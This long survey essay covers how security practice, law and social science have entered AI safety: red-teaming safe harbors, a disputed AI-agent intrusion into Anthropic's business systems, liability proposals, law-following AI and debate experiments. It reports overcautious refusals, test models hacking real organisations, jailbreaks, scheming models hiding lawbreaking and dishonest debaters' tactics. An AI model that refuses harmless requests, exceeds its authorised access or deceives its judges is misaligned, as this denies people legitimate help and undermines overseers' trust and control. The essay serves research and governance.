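Later work has extended the levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the strongest states. A second RAND report applies five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

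Companies have been less careful about preventing attacks from their own test environments on outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models hacked real organisations during its tests. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that recent failures of this kind at AI companies came from faulty test environments and that cybersecurity standards already years old would have prevented them. If so, companies that had hired security engineers to protect the model weights did not apply the same discipline to their experiments.

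### Bug bounties and outside testers

Security specialists have had three decades to work out how an outsider should report a flaw (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, gives the maker an agreed period (usually 90 days) to fix the flaw, and then publishes. A bug bounty adds a payment, and a safe harbor adds a promise not to sue a finder who acted in good faith and followed the rules.

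AI companies adopted the whole arrangement for their ordinary software, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all run bug bounties. They have done less to get outsiders to report flaws in the models themselves. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

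*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of what an outside tester has to do, such as getting a model to produce forbidden content. The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as breaking into someone's account. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work.

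Part of the problem is that a careful tester who rewords a dangerous request 100 times looks exactly like an attacker. Closing accounts after a few suspicious requests is one of a company's best defences, but it can also shut out these testers. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two separate protections. A legal safe harbor would stop the company from suing the tester, for instance under the American law against unauthorised computer access. A technical safe harbor would protect the tester's account, either by having a university or other independent body vouch for the tester beforehand or by having the company offer a proper appeal afterwards.

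The group's evidence came largely from informal discussions among its members and their colleagues, who were already doing this research. It may understate the problem because it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely, and it cannot show how common suspensions were. Before the proposal was published, an early draft led OpenAI to widen its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety.

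In 2025 Longpre and a larger group argued for standard reports, wider disclosure programmes and a way to send one report to every company it concerns. A trick that makes one model leak private data often works on rival models too, but testers usually report it to only one company. The group has since built a tool, FLARE-AI, with 49 experts from 32 organisations. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the tool is still a demonstration and delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

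Legal protection has advanced about as far. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounties for others, announced a voluntary safe harbor for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop reported that it was modelled partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it reviewed. The federal government has also added uncertainty. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that during the government's dispute with Anthropic over a new model in June, observers asked whether officials were creating unwritten rules for such research.

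Model flaws also fit awkwardly into a disclosure process designed for software. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it's undesirable, attackers could soon do harm with it and a specific repair exists. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall outside that definition. If a chatbot tends to flatter its users, the developer has no patch to install, so it's unclear how keeping the problem secret for 90 days would help anyone.

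Bug bounties are well established for companies' software but only partly for models. For example, Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 cover infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its restrictions. The rules give an email address for reporting jailbreaks.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

The same rules give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester has acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to almost identical wording two years earlier, because it lets the company being tested decide who deserves protection. The clause became important in October 2026.

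Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic under its disclosure programme. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

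Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. A spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into its own software before giving up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

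Whether Cathedral followed the rules is harder to settle. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following them, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security consequences. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Both positions appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s reporting.

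Under Anthropic's May rules, testers should do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists and should avoid deliberately reading communications. Looking at salaries and internal messages seems to conflict with those rules. But testers who report only that they could get in may be told that nothing valuable was exposed. Cathedral also stood to gain from a dramatic result because it sells security tools to the US government, while Anthropic stood to gain from a modest one. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s request, thought that the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

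An independent referee could have examined the logs and decided whether Cathedral had gone too far, but Anthropic's rules don't provide for one. The case also bears out RAND's warning about algorithmic insights, because the weights stayed safe but outsiders gained access to messages about advanced models through a supplier's software.

### The British institute's new name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the British institute was changing "Safety" in its name to "Security". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team in the institute to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and ruled out an institute focus on bias or freedom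 of speech.

In this case a minister introduced the word "security", and the institute's name changed more than its work. Kyle said that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The new team was a real addition, but the name alone is uptake of the first degree. The current mission description on the AI Security Institute's government page is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't mention attackers.

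Critics worried about what the new name would leave out. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the government seemed to be moving from "safety" towards "national security", as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, who had done the hazard analysis of Codex, welcomed attention to the risks of military AI but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security". She wanted the kind of independent evaluation that safety-critical systems receive, insulated from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the new name had also announced a government partnership with Anthropic.

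### Harm without an attacker

Both criticisms reflect a broader objection that people who look for attackers will overlook harm that occurs without one. Suppose a model ranks job applicants and scores women slightly lower than equally qualified men. Nobody has broken in and no single ranking looks like a failure, so a red team could work for months without finding anything. The harm appears only in the average over thousands of applicants, and security engineers have learned to distrust averages.

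Defending against attackers can even cause harm of this sort. Feffer and colleagues cite research on models trained so hard to refuse dangerous requests that they would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. A test that counts only successful attacks would record that refusal as a success.

Defenders of the security approach can answer that many of its safeguards work whatever causes the trouble. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it either for an attacker or by mistake. Thallam's argument about test environments supports this, because those incidents had no outside attacker and ordinary security measures would still have stopped them. The word "security" also doesn't have to exclude a system that causes harm by itself. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well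 as from people who misuse them.

That answer is convincing for harms that a company can prevent by restricting access or permissions. It doesn't help the job applicants, because the model that ranks them has exactly the access it needs and is doing the task its owner gave it.

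## Law as outside constraint and as a way to write rules for AI

If a hiring model scores a woman too low, she can sue the employer for discrimination, even though nobody attacked the model. Law can therefore reach harms that a security engineer would miss. Lawyers have offered AI safety both a constraint on companies and a method for writing and applying rules. The constraint is that companies must pay for the harm they cause or obey rules meant to prevent it. The method is useful because AI developers now write rules for their models, and lawyers have spent centuries working out how to write rules and apply them to cases nobody foresaw.

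### The price of a precaution

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. People owe a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an AI company could repair a weakness in a model for $7 million, and that without the repair there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected loss (P × L) is $10 million, which is more than the repair costs, so the company owes the repair. But a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the repair and accept a small risk of bankruptcy.

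Victims also have to prove the negligence. A customer whose data a coding agent destroyed could point out that the company should have kept backups where the agent couldn't reach them. It is much harder to say what a developer should have done about a flaw somewhere among billions of parameters. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see. No doctor can check its findings by eye, so B, the burden of taking precautions, has no sensible value, and courts may reason backwards from the accident. Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the accident. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

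### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had mostly researched climate change, proposed changes to American law that address both problems. He would deal with the problem of proof through strict liability, under which a victim does not have to show carelessness. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already make people pay for the harm these activities cause, however careful they were, and could treat the training of unpredictable AI systems the same way.

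Strict liability does not solve the problem of bankruptcy, because the company in the example would still expect to pay no more than $5 million for the disaster. Weil would therefore expand punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation. His summary for an AI safety forum, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), argues that nobody can collect full damages after a large enough catastrophe, so a court should charge the company for that risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident occurs.

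Suppose the same weakness also creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs $10 million. The large disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would leave $50 billion of the loss unpaid, so the expected unpaid loss is $5 million. To make the company's expected payment for the smaller accident rise by that $5 million, the court must set punitive damages at $500 million.

| What the company might pay | Chance | Amount | Expected cost |
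|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the small accident | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Punitive damages for the small accident | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 million |
| Everything it owns, after the disaster | 1 in 10,000 | $50 billion | $5 million |
| Total | | | $10.1 million |

The $7 million repair is now the cheaper choice. Weil would also require companies to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A company could then train or release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. This helps when the company's own executives don't take the risk seriously.

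American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. Legislatures can also announce a rule in advance, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

### Objections to relying on liability

Readers of the forum asked what would happen if a disaster came without any smaller accident first, and Weil agreed that his framework "wouldn't work very well" in that case. He also accepted that companies might learn to prevent the accidents that trigger damages without making a disaster less likely. To address this, he would make the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. That is sound in theory, but a court would have to estimate the probabilities in the table, and Anthropic's own staff could not agree on a probability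 of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 after six months of work.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives, partly because it copes badly with very large harms. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that companies create risks for other people without paying for them. Regulators have to know which precautions work, and in AI nobody is sure. Liability has an advantage here because a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to find out. It loses that advantage if the company doesn't expect to have to pay.

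Other critics object to strict liability itself. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that it would make businesses buy insurance that partly duplicates existing coverage, and that the people it is meant to protect would pay for this through higher prices. They would be worse off overall if the gain in safety were smaller than the extra cost. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes that ordinary policies would not cover anyway. Htin adds that strict liability could stifle open-source development. He prefers negligence, with B redefined as the cost of following a recognised safety standard.

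Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that many innovations had limited liability, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches. But both needed permission from American regulators, so the companies still faced scrutiny.

### Liability proposals in Congress

By autumn 2026, politicians of both parties were promoting liability, for different reasons. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks considered existing liability law more effective than new rules. The administration was relying on law with few precedents for who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer must be.

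Members of Congress wanted to change that law:

- In September, senators debated a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
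- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. The announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

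The SAFE AI Act's discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). As of 4 December, none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, are preparing further bills that include liability provisions, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

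Law as a constraint has reached the fourth degree of uptake, power over decisions, where legislatures have acted. The European Union's AI Office can demand changes and impose fines, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. Liability is less advanced. Courts can already order a negligent AI company to pay damages, but the punitive damages and compulsory insurance that Weil recommends are still proposals.

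### Contracts with gaps

Law also offers a way to write rules for the AI system itself. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, compares the instructions people give machines with contracts. No contract covers everything. A farmer might promise to deliver peas on Tuesday without mentioning what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee every event, and writing down all those they can foresee would cost too much. Designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training.

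Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that carries boxes across a room and knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replace the robot with a worker whose contract pays per box. The contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase. Courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and the worker knows that breaking things can mean paying for them or getting fired.

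They also borrow a finding from economics. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect creativity, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. By the same reasoning, a designer might deliberately reward a self-driving car less for speed, because a strong reward for speed could outweigh the weaker signals for courtesy to other drivers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect gaps in their instructions and build machines that can look elsewhere for the missing terms. They don't show how to build one. A worker avoids breaking a vase partly from fear of losing income, which a robot doesn't have. But the comparison presents misspecified goals as a permanent condition that designers have to plan for, rather than a mistake that better engineers would avoid.

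### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The law is the most obvious place for a machine to find the missing terms. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings should obey the people who direct them only within the law. In one of their scenarios, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey such an order. Liability is a weak safeguard here because immunity often protects governments and officials from lawsuits.

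The agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. Legislators have already moved slightly in this direction. The California and New York laws refer to the risk of a model doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Cullen O'Keefe first set out the idea in forum posts in 2022, beginning with *Law-Following AI 1*. One reader objected that developers would do better to encode human preferences, since an AI that respected them would obey any good law anyway. O'Keefe thought most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that simply pursued their own objectives. The objection depends on developers being able to encode human preferences, which is still an unsolved problem.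 O'Keefe's proposal has a similar weakness, because developers still need a way to make a model obey the law reliably, and a scheming model could hide its lawbreaking as well as its goals.

Law and AI safety came into contact late, partly because of technology. Legal scholars had long assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code, which works for a speed limit but not for "reasonable care". Language models can instead read the statute itself. The fields also had separate audiences. *Law-Following AI* is 73 pages long in the *Fordham Law Review*, and Weil's law-review article on liability is 80. When the AI safety podcast AXRP interviewed Weil in April 2024, the host expected most listeners to have trouble with the term "tort law" (AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024)).

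The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, has done much to connect them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields. Several of them then wrote a survey with AI researchers that went through review on OpenReview, a platform that machine-learning venues use.

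*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, the survey by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), calls the subject "legal alignment" and separates three uses of law. Developers can train a system to comply with legal rules, teach it to interpret its instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, or model its relationships on legal ones. Agency law, for example, governs people who act for others. It sometimes requires them to ask for clarification, and it limits what they may delegate. Applied to the coding agent that repairs live servers, these rules would suggest that it should ask before deleting accounts and shouldn't give a helper agent more authority than it has.

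Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, because much harmful conduct is legal. They also leave open whose law applies when an agent's developer, servers, user and victims are in different countries.

### One rule, three readings

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, depends on written rules. A model drafts an answer, a copy of the model criticises it against a randomly chosen rule, and the model revises it. Later, a model judges which of two answers fits a rule better, and developers use those judgments to train the model. How the judging model interprets a rule therefore shapes how the trained model behaves.

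*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an AI can apply a written rule. The researchers gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. In the scenario, a couple asked to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

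"Minimize harm" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a truthful post naming a builder who did poor work.

| Method | Reading of the rule | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Text, read narrowly | "Harm" means physical injury, and the post injures nobody | Writes the post as asked |
| Purpose | The rule exists to protect people, and that includes their reputation and livelihood | Describes the bad work but leaves out the builder's name |
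| Precedent | In an earlier case, the chatbot named a landlord after a tenant supplied photographs | Asks for photographs, then names the builder |

A lawyer could dispute any of these readings. For instance, the ordinary meaning of "harm" arguably covers damage to a business. Choosing a method narrows such disputes without ending them, and it lets other people check the reasoning.

He and colleagues tested the problem with 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five language models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, giving the models instructions on how to interpret the rule usually reduced disagreement.

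In a second experiment, one model judged each answer under 12 different interpretive strategies, and the researchers used another model to rewrite disputed rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the judgments find that an answer complies. It is 0 when all 12 judgments agree, about 0.81 when they split nine to three, and 1 when they split evenly. Entropy averaged 0.345 for a rule that an answer must "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights. The average fell to 0.096 when the rule instead required that an answer not "infringe upon" them.

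Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They changed one rule from requiring answers to "discourage and oppose" torture to requiring that answers not "promote or condone" it. A pancake recipe clearly passes the new rule, but it is unclear whether it passes the old one. Some of the measured disagreement probably arose because the rules were irrelevant to the conversation. A court would first ask whether a rule applies, a step that He and colleagues found missing from Constitutional AI.

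### Constitutions without courts

Claude's original constitution took its name from law and some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, alongside others based on Apple's terms of service. Its training procedure borrowed much less from law, since it drew principles at random, so none outranked another, and no judgment bound a later one. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's revised constitution of 2026 no longer incorporates those legal texts but tries to give better guidance on conflicts between values. In that respect, its method is slightly closer to law's.

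OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, came closer to legal method. It required models to comply with applicable laws and ranked the sources of instructions in a "chain of command", much as the US Constitution places federal law above state law. Armies and computer systems also rank instructions, so the ranking alone doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from law.

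In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explained that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Lawyers would recognise this as a move from rules, such as "drive below 50", towards standards, such as "drive safely". Standards adapt better to new situations, but somebody has to interpret them each time. Judges do this in public, give reasons, and answer to higher courts. An AI company writes its own standards and trains the model that applies them, and users have no court where they can challenge the model's interpretation.

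Public evidence suggests that law has not gained a foothold as a way to guide AI systems. Its uptake is mostly at the first degree, shared vocabulary. The Model Spec's ranking is a partial exception. Researchers have also used legal interpretation in experiments, but there is little sign that any AI company regularly uses it to train or test its models.

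## Social science, human experiments and valid measurement

A written rule can guide a model's training only if someone judges correctly which answers follow it. In 2019 OpenAI planned to get these judgments from people. But an AI that learns what people want by asking them questions will also pick up their biases and the gaps in their knowledge. Two OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, wanted to know how well people could judge answers, so in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) they asked for help from people who knew how to run experiments on human judgment.

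### People as stand-ins for machines

Their main example was debate, a training method that Irving and others had proposed the year before. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train the systems to win. Suppose you ask where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first says your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. You can judge this debate by following the exchange, even if you knew nothing about passports beforehand.

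The hope behind debate is that honesty wins because a liar always faces an opponent who can expose the lie, but that depends on the judge. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out will get better answers from a debate than from thinking alone. If the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, the best way to win is to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they didn't know whether people were above it.

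The AI systems of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. One debater would tell the truth and the other would lie about something the experimenters knew and the judge did not. In an early prototype, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge a single pixel of it. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could catch the liar by asking both debaters to list details of the picture quickly, which is hard for a human liar and might be easy for an AI. The experiment would then make debate look safer than it is. Irving and Askell wanted experienced experimenters partly to avoid mistakes like this.

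When OpenAI announced its paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), it said it was hiring social scientists to do this work full time. It listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as relevant, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. The job was narrower than this list suggests, since OpenAI wanted people who could design rigorous experiments on how humans judge arguments. An anthropologist who studies communities affected by AI, or a sociologist who studies companies, had no obvious role.

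Many readers took the title more literally. A computational cognitive scientist later tried to correct them in an online post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. The writer estimated that there were perhaps zero to two such jobs a year. An applicant for a similar job at DeepMind had told the writer that the early stages of hiring covered neural networks and coding but not research on people. The writer fitted the job description but thought copying AI experiments with human participants sounded "not fun", because it had little to do with understanding how people work.

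### What the debate experiments found

OpenAI's team first planned a conventional experiment that would show written debates to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no argument, or only one side's explanation. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they gave this up during 2019 because they worried that the workers would rush, and because results were still unreliable when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The team then set a target for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time in ten minutes or less. It tested debates mostly in-house and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new way to win. This was faster than comparing groups statistically, but it was closer to debugging a product than to social science.

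The debates were about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a vague word and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy didn't know which point was now in dispute. With human debaters, a teammate could play the copy.

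In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported another trick, for which they found no remedy. A liar could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither debater could locate. If one step in 200 is wrong and the judge can check only ten at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is also what a liar would say about a sound argument. Irving and Askell had written that a negative result would be valuable, and this was one. But Barnes and Christiano thought the approaches they wanted to try next were "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research" than through experiments on people.

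Later studies of debate were more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a story they hadn't read, while debaters who had read it quoted passages. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. When AI models replaced the students, the advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for a single adviser), partly because the models quoted much less of the story.

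*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied AI debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate again helped people more than a single adviser did, but those who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people online for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of them started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

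Guessing at random between two statements would be right half the time, so debate took these judges from below chance to slightly above it. The two groups also started ten points apart, so comparing their gains overstates debate's advantage. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate brought no improvement.

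Irving and Askell had wanted people to play the part of machines in experiments. Models can now debate fluently, and researchers often use weaker models in place of the human judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label training data, "not mainly as human assistance". Machine judges are cheap and sometimes more accurate than people. In Rahman's study, models playing people with assigned backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, while human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

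Machine judges don't always react as people do, though. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Results from machine judges therefore can't show whether people are good enough judges, which was the question in 2019.

Irving continued this work elsewhere. He led an alignment team at DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the British AI institute, according to a profile from LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. He has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on superintelligence alignment, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

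UK AISI has made the 2019 paper part of a funding call. The institute's *Cognitive Science* asks researchers to repeat the cross-examination experiments and to test with people a newer form of debate, designed to handle mistakes that nobody can locate. It also calls for trials in which human auditors look for sabotage in an AI's work when nearly all of it is harmless, a version of the attention problem that Mackworth studied in 1950.

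The institute's staff also includes practitioners such as Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, who is its research director for societal impacts. Yet when he and others proposed a workshop for cognitive scientists in 2026, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still described their discipline's part in shaping frontier AI as limited.

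### A benchmark called "harmlessness"

The debate experiments had right answers to check results against, but many safety tests do not. Researchers can't observe a model's harmlessness directly, so they have to choose something to count instead. Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality. They call a quality that can't be observed directly a construct, and by the 1950s they had worked out ways to check a test's construct validity, or whether it measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

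Suppose a benchmark named "harmlessness" sends a model 100 dangerous requests and counts the refusals. The figures below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 100 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Dangerous requests answered with help that works | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent requests refused, out of 100 | 60 | 3 | 100 |

The benchmark uses only the first row, so it ranks A above B. But A gives attackers working help four times as often as B, and it refuses most innocent questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The third model gets a perfect score but is useless. None of the three rows would detect a chatbot that flatters someone into a bad decision, because that conversation contains no dangerous request. The benchmark measures readiness to refuse, which is worth knowing but much narrower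 than its name implies.

Two standard checks would expose the problem. Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and a test should not agree equally well with measures of something else (discriminant validity). If refusal counts rise with needless refusals but bear no relation to experts' ratings of how much the answers would help an attacker, the benchmark fails both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts these checks into mathematical form with a latent factor model. In a simple version, a model's score on test *i* is

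xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

where θ is the hidden quality, λᵢ is how strongly the test reflects it, and εᵢ is error. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, two tests of the same quality should have a correlation of λ₁λ₂. For λ values of 0.9 and 0.8, that is 0.72. A correlation near zero would mean that at least one of the tests hardly reflects the quality at all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

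The fault often begins before anyone writes a test question. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. For harmlessness, the first is the background concept, everything people might mean by the word. The second is a precise definition, such as "gives no information that would materially help someone injure others". The third is the instrument, which consists of the requests and the scoring rule, and the fourth is the resulting scores. They observe that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level. An expanded version, *Position* (2025), adds that people from outside the field could join the argument at that level, since disputing a definition doesn't require writing code.

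For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of realistic tasks.

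Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Small differences in score can easily be due to chance. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, the margin of error on the three-point gap is about nine points, assuming their results are independent.

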